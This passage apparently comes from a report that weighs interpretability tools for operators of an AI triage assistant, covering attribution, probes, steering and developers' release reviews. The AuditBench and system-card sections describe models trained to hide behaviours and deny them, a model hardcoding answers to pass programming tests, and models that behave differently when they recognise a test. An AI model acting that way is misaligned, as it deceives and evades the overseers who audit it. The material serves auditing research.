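The output direction of a letter is the list of weights the model uses to score that letter at the end. Features that were most active on the options and instructions made up 93.2 percent of the total absolute contribution in Gemma 4B and 91.9 percent in Gemma 12B. The medical features contributed nothing because they were inactive.

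A feature can make up a large share of this total and still have little influence on the choice. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the score of all four letters and another adds 1 to the score of C only. The first makes up 20 of the 21 points, or 95 percent, but the second decides the answer. The gap between the chosen letter and the runner-up is more informative. In Gemma 12B, the features that were most active within the case supplied 22.6 percent of that gap, compared with 8.1 percent of the total.

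The calculation also leaves out the later layers, which make up about a third of the network in Gemma 12B. Intervening on the directions associated with the letter format in Gemma 4B changed at most two of the 60 answers.

The internal results are consistent with the formats diverging when the model selects an answer, but they don't establish it. The behavioral tests were more useful to an operator, who can run them even on a rented model. They showed that the format matters, that its effect differs between models, and that reordering the options removes most of the gap for one model.

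### Testing internal tools when a model's explanation is wrong

An operator can also simply ask a model why it gave an answer. If the model gives an accurate account, an internal tool that recovers the same account adds nothing, however impressive it looks. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a benchmark around this problem. They express it as a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's decisions:

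gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is a set of earlier examples, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. The *mutual information* I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X do. If I is 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats the explanation, both the mutual information and the gain are zero.

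Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as brand, price and condition. Each rule is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. The rules use one to four of the ten fields. A rule that uses only one might be "yes if the car is used". The other scenarios concern choosing a film and identifying policy violations.

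A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly. Another third learned to give confident explanations based on fields unrelated to the rule. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and tried to write the rule behind them. In some conditions it also received the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs. GPT-4.1 then used the written rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs, and the score was the share it predicted correctly.

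### Gradient attribution

The best internal method in these tests was a form of *gradient attribution*. Like leave-one-out, it scores the parts of an input, but it deletes nothing. It calculates how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. For a yes-or-no decision, the score of token t is

s(t) = ‖ ∂Δ / ∂e(t) ‖, where Δ = logit(yes) − logit(no)

Here e(t) is the list of numbers the model first uses to represent the token, and a logit is the raw score the model later turns into a probability. If the list had only two numbers, and Δ rose by 3 for each unit of the first and by 4 for each unit of the second, the token's score would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score of a field such as "price" is the sum of its tokens' scores.

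Gradient attribution needs only one run of the model and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is, because the backward pass yields the scores of all tokens at once. But companies that rent out their models don't provide gradients, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes.

With gradients, as with leave-one-out, two phrases can both score near zero when either one alone is enough for the label. The formula above also gives the size of an effect but not its direction. RelP (relevance patching), the variant that did best, uses modified rules for passing scores backward through the network.

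For a car that the model bought because it was used, RelP gave "condition" the highest score, 7.85, but "price" was close behind at 6.82. Across the car models, price averaged 7.3 even when the rule ignored it, while color averaged 1.8 when ignored. Prices take up more tokens, which probably explains part of this difference. An operator should therefore compare a field's score with its usual level as well as with other fields' scores.

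### What internal access added in Pando

The table shows how often each source of information led to a correct prediction, for each kind of explanation the models had learned to give. The margins of error are about two points.

| Information used | Correct explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
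| Examples and plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Examples and SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Ten examples, searched by a program | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

(Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another between the input and the output.)

Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were correct, and slightly worse than not asking when they were misleading. RelP was nearly as accurate in all three conditions, which is an advantage because an operator usually doesn't know whether to believe a model's explanation. SAE features and circuit tracing didn't reliably improve on the ten examples.

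The last row shows a program that had no access to the model's internals. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted any of the ten examples, and took the vote of the rest. With misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which no operator would know about a real assistant. But its result shows that better use of the same examples can replace part of what an internal tool supplies.

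RelP was more clearly ahead at identifying which fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Without explanations, RelP reached 78.4 percent, the program 68.0 percent and the examples alone 61.6 percent. Knowing the fields isn't enough to recover the whole rule, because a tree that uses four fields contains 15 questions, too many for ten examples to determine. For such rules, RelP predicted only 60.8 percent of decisions correctly.

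The advantage also depends on the number of examples. With three examples, RelP led by about ten points when explanations were absent or misleading, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50. The operator of a triage assistant has thousands of past messages with the assistant's labels, so a shortage of examples is rarely the problem. Correct answers are scarce, but the operator doesn't need them to predict what the model does.

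More important for an operator, the benchmark excluded input perturbation and required all methods to work with the same ten inputs. When an AI agent searching for better methods proposed changing field values, the researchers told it that this was not allowed. The restriction makes the comparison fair, but an operator can edit inputs freely. Zhong and colleagues did so themselves to establish which fields each model used. They replaced a field's value 10,000 times, kept the other fields fixed, and checked whether the decision changed.

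An operator could do something similar on a smaller scale by changing each of the ten fields once in each of the ten examples. This takes 100 extra runs, or more if numerical fields need several values. Pando doesn't compare RelP with this approach.

### Why the other tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues suggest that many internal tools detect what the task contains rather than what decides the output. Every car in the test has a brand, so a feature for car brands is active whether or not the rule uses the brand. On the used-car example, one SAE method listed features for programming concepts, artistic expressions and legal standards. A version filtered by keywords found features for the condition of goods, but also for BMW and car safety, and the list didn't show which of them affected the decision.

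To test this explanation, the researchers analyzed how the tools' scores varied across 80 car models and the five binary fields. The table gives the share of the variation that depended on which field was scored, and the additional share that depended on whether the rule used that field.

| Method | Which field it was | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
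| SAE features weighted by rarity | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |

(The *logit lens* converts the activations of an early or middle layer directly into predictions of the next token.)

A single RelP score distinguished the fields a rule used from those it ignored, with an average AUROC of 0.90. SAE features showed which fields were present, but their scores were no better than guessing at identifying which ones the rule used, with an average AUROC of about 0.50.

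*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found that internal methods disagree about which features matter. Gradient-based rankings of 116 SAE features agreed moderately with rankings from SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, but the weights of a probe on SAE features were largely unrelated to either. An operator who treated a probe's weights as a list of causes could therefore reach quite different conclusions from one who used gradients.

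### How far the result extends

A member of the *Pando* team advises readers, in a post about the benchmark, to trust its negative results more than its positive ones. Each field in the benchmark corresponds to a few specific tokens, which suits methods that score tokens, such as gradients. The urgency of a patient's message may instead depend on how several sentences fit together, in which case gradients might be much less useful.

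The negative result for SAEs comes from SAEs trained on the original Gemma model. The researchers didn't retrain them on the fine-tuned copies, partly because of the cost, so the SAEs may lack features for whatever the fine-tuning added. The result still applies to most operators, who would use a published SAE rather than train one. The models are also small, with 2 billion parameters, and follow simple artificial rules.

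The main comparison did not include supervised probes. The AI agent tried them during its search, which covered 78 variants in about 25 hours, and discarded them along with SAE features and attention weights. The agent's best method improved on RelP by only one or two points. Ten examples are very few for training a probe, so the benchmark doesn't show how probes would perform with the hundreds of labels they usually get.

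*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten linear probes alongside other internal methods on a single altered model. The researchers built the probes on the original model and fixed the layer for each before applying it to the altered one. An auditor could do the same without any labelled examples from the model under suspicion.

### Whether AuditBench agrees

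Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of hidden behaviors in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They report that the models trained on documents at first admitted the behavior in response to about half of the test prompts, so they trained all the models not to confess.

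An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were black-box ones in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read all the responses. These raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. One had the investigated model continue plain text outside the chat format, and another had it write the user's next message.

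Internal tools helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. With these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With models trained using the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than without them. Overall, SAEs helped little with any type of model.

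SAE features did help in one case, with a model that was biased against regulating AI. The agent caught the bias in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had SAE features, which pointed it toward questions about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

The agent sometimes failed to make use of the evidence a tool gave it. One model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A human auditor, or a stronger agent than the Claude Haiku 4.5 they used, might have made better use of the same clue.

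AuditBench therefore supports Pando's finding that published SAEs add little, and extends it to a much larger model. It can't confirm Pando's positive result, because its tools did not include gradient attribution. They also did not include supervised probes.

The two benchmarks also define a fair comparison differently. The post about *Pando* objects that AuditBench gave a black-box tool called Petri a large budget, while the SAE tool covered only a fixed set of 50 prompts. The objection applies to the tools that won, which also ran the model on many new prompts, but Petri is a poor example because the agent did worse with it (30.9 percent) than with conversation alone. The winning tools' lead may come partly from sampling more of the model's behavior, and an SAE applied to the same prompts might have done better than it did on 50 generic ones.

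### What an internal method has to beat

An operator should compare an internal method with the best that can be done without internal access for the same time and money. Beating ten random examples or the model's first answer to a direct question is too low a standard. When the goal is to find a hidden fault, the right comparison is testing with a large and varied set of prompts. When the goal is to measure the influence of one factor, it is testing with edited inputs and a paraphrase baseline.

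Gradients have an advantage over edited inputs mainly when the text is long. For a short portal message, leave-one-out is affordable even with a rented model. For a 2,000-word chart, an operator with an open model could use gradients to find the ten highest-scoring passages in one backward pass, then delete each one to see whether the label changes. This takes 11 more runs, compared with 2,001 for leave-one-out, but it can miss passages that repeat each other.

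If the clinic currently rents its model, getting internal access also means switching to an open one. RelP improved predictions of a model's decisions by about four to six points compared with ten examples alone. That gain would not justify the switch if the open model mislabelled more patients' messages than the rented one.

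## Does finding a fault inside the model make it possible to fix it?

Suppose the clinic now runs an open model, and a probe can detect many of the emergencies that the assistant labels "not urgent". The clinic may still be unable to correct those labels by steering the model toward the answer the probe detects. Researchers have tried this on triage models with little success, although similar methods have repaired other faults.

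### How steering works

The simplest form of steering adds a direction d to the activation h at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength. If the activation is (2, 5), the direction is (1, 0) and α is 3, the later layers receive (5, 5). The direction can be a probe's weights, the difference between two groups' average activations, or an SAE feature.

With an SAE, the operator can also set a feature to a chosen strength. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual steps. The SAE encodes the activation, the operator changes one feature's strength from z to c, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The operator then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels out, which leaves

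h′ = h + (c − z)d

Raising "chest pain" from 1 to 4 therefore adds three times that feature's direction, while a feature already at 4 gets no push.

Both edits leave the model's weights unchanged, so the operator can switch them off at any time. But they apply to every message, including those the assistant already labels correctly, so the operator has to count the labels that steering makes wrong as well as those it corrects.

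### A test on missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested steering on 400 short triage cases. Each model read a patient's message or an encounter note and wrote, in its own words, whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. Of the 144 cases that physicians had judged hazardous, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65, and Steerling-8B, a model that routes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

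The researchers tried four ways to turn misses into detections. In Steerling, they set 20 hazard-related concepts to chosen values. In Qwen, they set 20 SAE features to their average strength in detected hazards. The other two methods are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activation of missed hazards from that of detected hazards and add the resulting direction, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

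| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
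| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling rows cover only cases that a physician wrote for the study.)

Turning the hazard concepts off worked best, although that should make hazards harder to detect. Random concepts did about as well, so choosing concepts by name gave the researchers no useful control. Some of the label changes may not have come from steering. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling and report no rerun without steering, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed anyway.

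The layer 23 direction did better, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 (45 to 56 percent) at strength 10. Basu and colleagues conclude that there is a wide gap between the information the model encodes and its output, and that steering may be fundamentally unable to close it.

### Problems with the knowledge gap

The reported gap of 53 percentage points comes from subtracting Qwen's recall of 45 percent from the probe's AUROC of 98 percent. These are different measures, since only recall depends on a threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly and Qwen 281, which narrows the gap to 26 points. The probe's recall was also higher than Qwen's. It made only 15 errors, so it missed at most 15 hazards, and its recall was at least 90 percent, compared with Qwen's 45 percent.

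The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Half came from a physician and half from real patients' messages.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, with an AUROC of about 0.83. It would beat Qwen's accuracy without using any medical knowledge. The probe must have detected more than which source a case came from, because it was right on at least 65 of the 80 cases that this classifier would get wrong. But Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's results within each source, so nobody can tell how much it relied on the source.

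The probe was also nearly as accurate at the earliest layer as at the best one (382 correct answers versus 385). At the earliest layer, an average over all tokens contains little more than the words in the message. The probe may therefore have learned to recognize the vocabulary of hazardous cases rather than a judgment that Qwen had reached and failed to act on. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier would have helped to settle this.

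The probe had another advantage, since it learned from several hundred labelled cases what these physicians meant by a hazard, while Qwen got only a short instruction. At least 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or patients not taking their prescriptions, which a model could reasonably treat as not urgent.

### Problems with the corrections

The researchers classified Qwen's answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". But in the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" or similar phrases that weren't on the list. With a better list, 105 hazards counted as detected, and the number of misses fell from 79 to 39.

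Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates of steering, because they used the same list before and after steering. But they also used the list to sort the cases they built the steering direction from, so the direction may partly represent the difference between the phrases "your doctor" and "the patient's provider". If steering made Qwen switch from one phrase to the other, the study would count the hazard as corrected even though the advice was the same. They would have to rescore the steered answers with the better list to rule this out.

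They also tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they had used to build it. With 3,584 numbers per activation, even two random groups of that size would have different averages, and the direction between those averages would seem to separate them. The direction would probably separate new cases less well.

The random control is also incomplete, because computing time ran out before the researchers could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, their own direction produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random one produced a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably matters.

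More importantly, the study doesn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. A direction that made Qwen more likely to recommend a doctor for every message would also correct many misses and lose few correct detections, as this one did. In a portal where one message in 200 is urgent, raising recall from 45 to 56 percent would catch about one more emergency in every 2,000 messages. If steering also raised the false positive rate by three percentage points, nurses would get about 60 more false alarms in the same 2,000 messages.

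The SAE result is the least informative. The researchers trained the SAE on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with about ten in the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used. With so many active, a feature is unlikely to represent one clear concept.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. It's also possible that the edit barely changed the activations. Setting the features at double strength, or setting random features, didn't change any labels either. The study gives good reason to doubt that a high probe score leads to an easy repair, but it is weak evidence for a fundamental limit.

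### Why a good detector can steer badly

A cleaner experiment shows that there can be a real gap between detecting a fault and controlling it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented places and people, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real ones. But the model still made up answers, and adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made it do so more often.

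To get refusals, the researchers needed another direction, which they built from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot". The cosine between this direction and the one that detected invented names was 0.12, so a push of 10 units along the detecting direction moves the activation only 1.2 units toward refusal. Rotating the push by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction raises this to about 3.7 units. With the rotated direction, the model refused 73 percent of questions about obviously invented names and 60 percent of questions about plausible ones. It wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

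In the same model, one direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. Adding that direction removed the formatting from all test answers, and none of 100 random directions did. An instruction in the prompt also removed the formatting every time.

Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle between two directions doesn't predict whether steering will work, so the operator has to try the intervention to find out. For code formatting, a second direction that detected it was almost perpendicular to the one that worked for steering.

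There is also no reliable way to choose which direction to steer along. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception, while differences of means were better for steering it. The reverse was true for flattery of the user. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that none of seven ways of choosing a direction consistently raised the share of correct answers, although the tests were small.

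Steering can more easily change how often a model answers than what it has learned. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Because it also answered far more questions, wrong answers rose from about 14 to 43 percent of all questions.

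### Removing a factor from a decision

Steering has worked well where the aim was to stop a model from using certain information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. Instructions against bias worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favored Black and female candidates over otherwise identical applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning.

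The repair moves every activation to a neutral point along the directions for race and gender. For one direction u of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about men average 3 on the gender direction and texts about women average 1, then b is 2, and the edit gives every activation a value of 2 on that direction. The rest of the activation stays the same.

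Karvonen and Marks built the directions from artificial examples and tested them on real résumés, which is a much stronger test than reusing the same cases. In four open models, the differences fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The repair also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, even though the directions were built from explicit signals such as names.

The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the directions to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

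This was an easier task than the one Basu and colleagues set. The edit only had to make the model treat two versions of a résumé alike, not choose the right applicant. In triage, the same edit could do harm, because a patient's sex sometimes matters. An assistant that can't use that information may miss a possible pregnancy in a message about abdominal pain.

### Training with probes

Internal findings can also guide retraining. A team at Goodfire trained probes to find false claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026, *Features as Rewards*). When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good corrections.

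The complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent, but only 10 of those points came from the retrained model alone. Another 13 came from the corrections the probes triggered. The remaining 35 came from inserting those corrections while the model was still writing, after which it made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model made about 31 percent fewer false claims. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model.

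The retrained model made almost as many claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it wasn't just giving less information. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and nine other benchmark scores changed by one point or less. The main weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Using probes as the reward brought the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps to about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

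### Side effects outside the benchmark

Knowledge tests such as MMLU can miss important changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. The aim is to keep fine-tuning from building the trait into the weights.

Applying the method to hallucination left coherence and MMLU scores roughly stable but drastically changed the models' refusals. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. This drop was far larger than the reduction in hallucination, which the method was meant to treat.

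That side effect was welcome, but others weren't. When the researchers targeted flattery in Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, though the model gave fewer unsafe answers on another test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. An operator who had checked only MMLU would have missed these changes.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

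*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a repair based on internal findings should outperform prompting and fine-tuning, work in varied settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Few such repairs meet all three criteria.

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 23 methods of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. The table shows some results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. *LoRA* fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. A-PSR is a steering method that learns how strongly to steer at each token.

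| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but its answers strayed further from the question. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues combined 11 kinds of side effect with equal weights, no steering method on either model had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having worse side effects overall. Different weights could change the ranking. The last column matters to a clinic whose patients write in several languages, because a repair tested only in English may do more harm in other languages.

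*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, reports that the method compares well with prompting on simpler tasks but does worse on complex instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen brought steering with SAE features close to LoRA by choosing features with labelled data and tuning each one's strength, but prompting still did better. A clear description is a poor guide to how well a feature will steer. Across 90 SAEs, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered (a rank correlation of about 0.3).

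Most tasks in these benchmarks require a model to add something, such as a mention of baseball, which is easy to request in a prompt. The hiring study shows that an instruction to ignore something can fail. A clinic should therefore try a better prompt first, but test it on realistic messages.

Basu and colleagues provide little evidence for this comparison. They added a reminder about signs of urgency to Steerling's prompt, but they show the result only in a chart and didn't test the reminder on Qwen. They also could have fine-tuned Qwen on the labelled cases they used for the probe. Fine-tuning doesn't have to require a large budget. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* reports adapting an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to children's emergency triage on one GPU by training about 83 million added weights. In the audit by Aljohani and colleagues, fine-tuning also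 made a Qwen model less sensitive to irrelevant context. Fine-tuning can have side effects too, so the clinic would need to repeat its other tests.

### Using the probe as an alarm

As another option, Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag messages for a person. This only requires the probe to detect missed emergencies, and it can't turn a correct label into a wrong one.

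Suppose the assistant sorts 10,000 messages, 50 of them urgent, and labels 8,965 "not urgent", including ten emergencies. If a probe flags six of those ten emergencies and 2 percent of the 8,955 routine messages labeled "not urgent", nurses have to read 185 more messages to find six emergencies. The clinic can decide whether that is worth the time, and it can raise the probe's threshold if it isn't.

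The alarm still depends on the probe working on the clinic's own messages. A probe that had learned the vocabulary of physician-written cases might miss the same oddly worded emergencies as the assistant. Before nurses rely on the alarm, the clinic can check for this by running the probe in the background and comparing its flags with the decisions of clinicians who read the same messages without seeing the flags.

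## Which deployment decisions can each kind of finding support?

A probe alarm helps the clinic decide which messages a nurse should read, but other decisions about the assistant need other evidence. Orgad and colleagues judge a finding about a model's internals by its *concreteness*, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and its *validation*, which is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. They count only actions that people would not have taken without the finding.

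The finding "This feature is active on cardiac messages" does not include an action to take. The instruction "Send every message with a probe score above 2.1 to a nurse within ten minutes" is concrete, and the clinic can validate it by counting the emergencies it finds and the hours it takes. The alarm that Basu and colleagues suggested is concrete but not validated, because they said what to do but did not try it on live messages.

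The same two properties help with findings from input perturbation. If the flip rate is high, one concrete response is to remove gender from the input, but a paraphrase baseline can show in advance that removing it would achieve little.

| Decision | Usable evidence | Test needed before acting | What the evidence can't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or replace a model | Labelled cases, edits with a paraphrase baseline, calibration; internal evidence as a supplement | Both models on the same recent messages | A claim that the model has no hidden fault |
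| Send a case to a person | A confidence score or probe that ranks errors well | Labelled cases near the threshold and a random sample beyond it | Leaving all other cases unchecked |
| Block a request | A probe, followed by a language model | False alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Suspending an account after one alarm |
| Repair a fault | Edits that reproduce the fault, activation changes that remove it | Comparison with a better prompt and fine-tuning, on new cases | Assuming that a direction that detects the fault will also fix it |
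| Explain a decision to the person affected | Edits to that person's own case, records of who decided what | Reruns, paraphrases and joint deletions | Giving the model's own account, or a feature description, as the reason |
| Investigate an incident | Saved inputs and outputs, reruns, edits; internal methods for ideas about the cause | Reproducing the fault, then searching other records for it | Concluding from a partial search that nobody else was affected |

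Sending a case to a person needs the least evidence, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. This kind of routing is also one of the clearest practical successes of uncertainty scores. Orgad and colleagues cite a system that used uncertainty to decide which questions needed an expensive model, and matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98 percent lower cost. The same score may be good enough for routing but not for blocking requests or giving explanations, because mistakes there harm somebody directly.

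### Internal evidence in release reviews

Developers can read every activation in their own models, so their release reviews can help show how much evidence from activations can decide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 addresses a problem that behavioral tests can't solve alone. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use, and may not mention that it has recognized the test.

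To estimate this unmentioned awareness, Anthropic used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle described the activations at 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses in a contrived scenario that tests for blackmail. If any description suggested that the model was thinking about being tested, Anthropic counted the transcript as showing awareness. Opus 4.6 showed very high rates of awareness by this measure, often in transcripts where it wrote nothing about a test.

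Counting a transcript as aware when just one description in 50 mentions a test sets a low bar. If each description had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 64 percent of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. An oracle might also infer a test from the contrived scenario, much as LIT supplied facts that were absent from the model it was reading.

More importantly, Anthropic also tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. The researchers built four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and another describing an ordinary conversation, and weakened each direction while the model ran. As a control, they used pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

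Weakening the direction that distinguishes tests from conversations made misaligned behavior moderately more common. The model mostly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt. Its rate of misaligned behavior rose above that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects, and rates of blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero throughout.

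Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes attempted misuse, in which case it would become suspicious of real attempts too. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and it didn't completely remove the model's awareness of being tested, so the true effect could be larger.

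Anthropic also looked for the SAE features whose activity had changed most during training and found no worrying pattern in Opus 4.6. It had used the same comparison on Sonnet 4.5 and found a large rise in test awareness. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, concluding that none of the increases in misaligned behavior it had found were serious enough to affect the release decision.

Later reviews use internal evidence more routinely. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to choose which training transcripts to examine more closely. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline flagged transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking were in the top 1 percent of their activity, then grouped and filtered them. This use of SAEs does not depend heavily on accurate feature descriptions. Reviewers can see from the transcript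 itself whether the model did anything wrong, so a bad description only wastes some reading time.

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 goes further by scoring how test awareness influenced the model. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

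cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43 percent whether to expect more harmful behavior in use than in the audit, which is what a release decision depends on. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the same card, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low but complains that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

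Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessments. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

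That verdict applies to Anthropic's whole argument, not to activations in particular. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR agreed mainly because of what the models were unable to do, rather than because of internal evidence about their intentions.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists probing among the techniques developers already use. It concludes that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the likely decline of current ones. Orgad and colleagues also consider credibly showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism to be a largely unsolved problem, even for open models.

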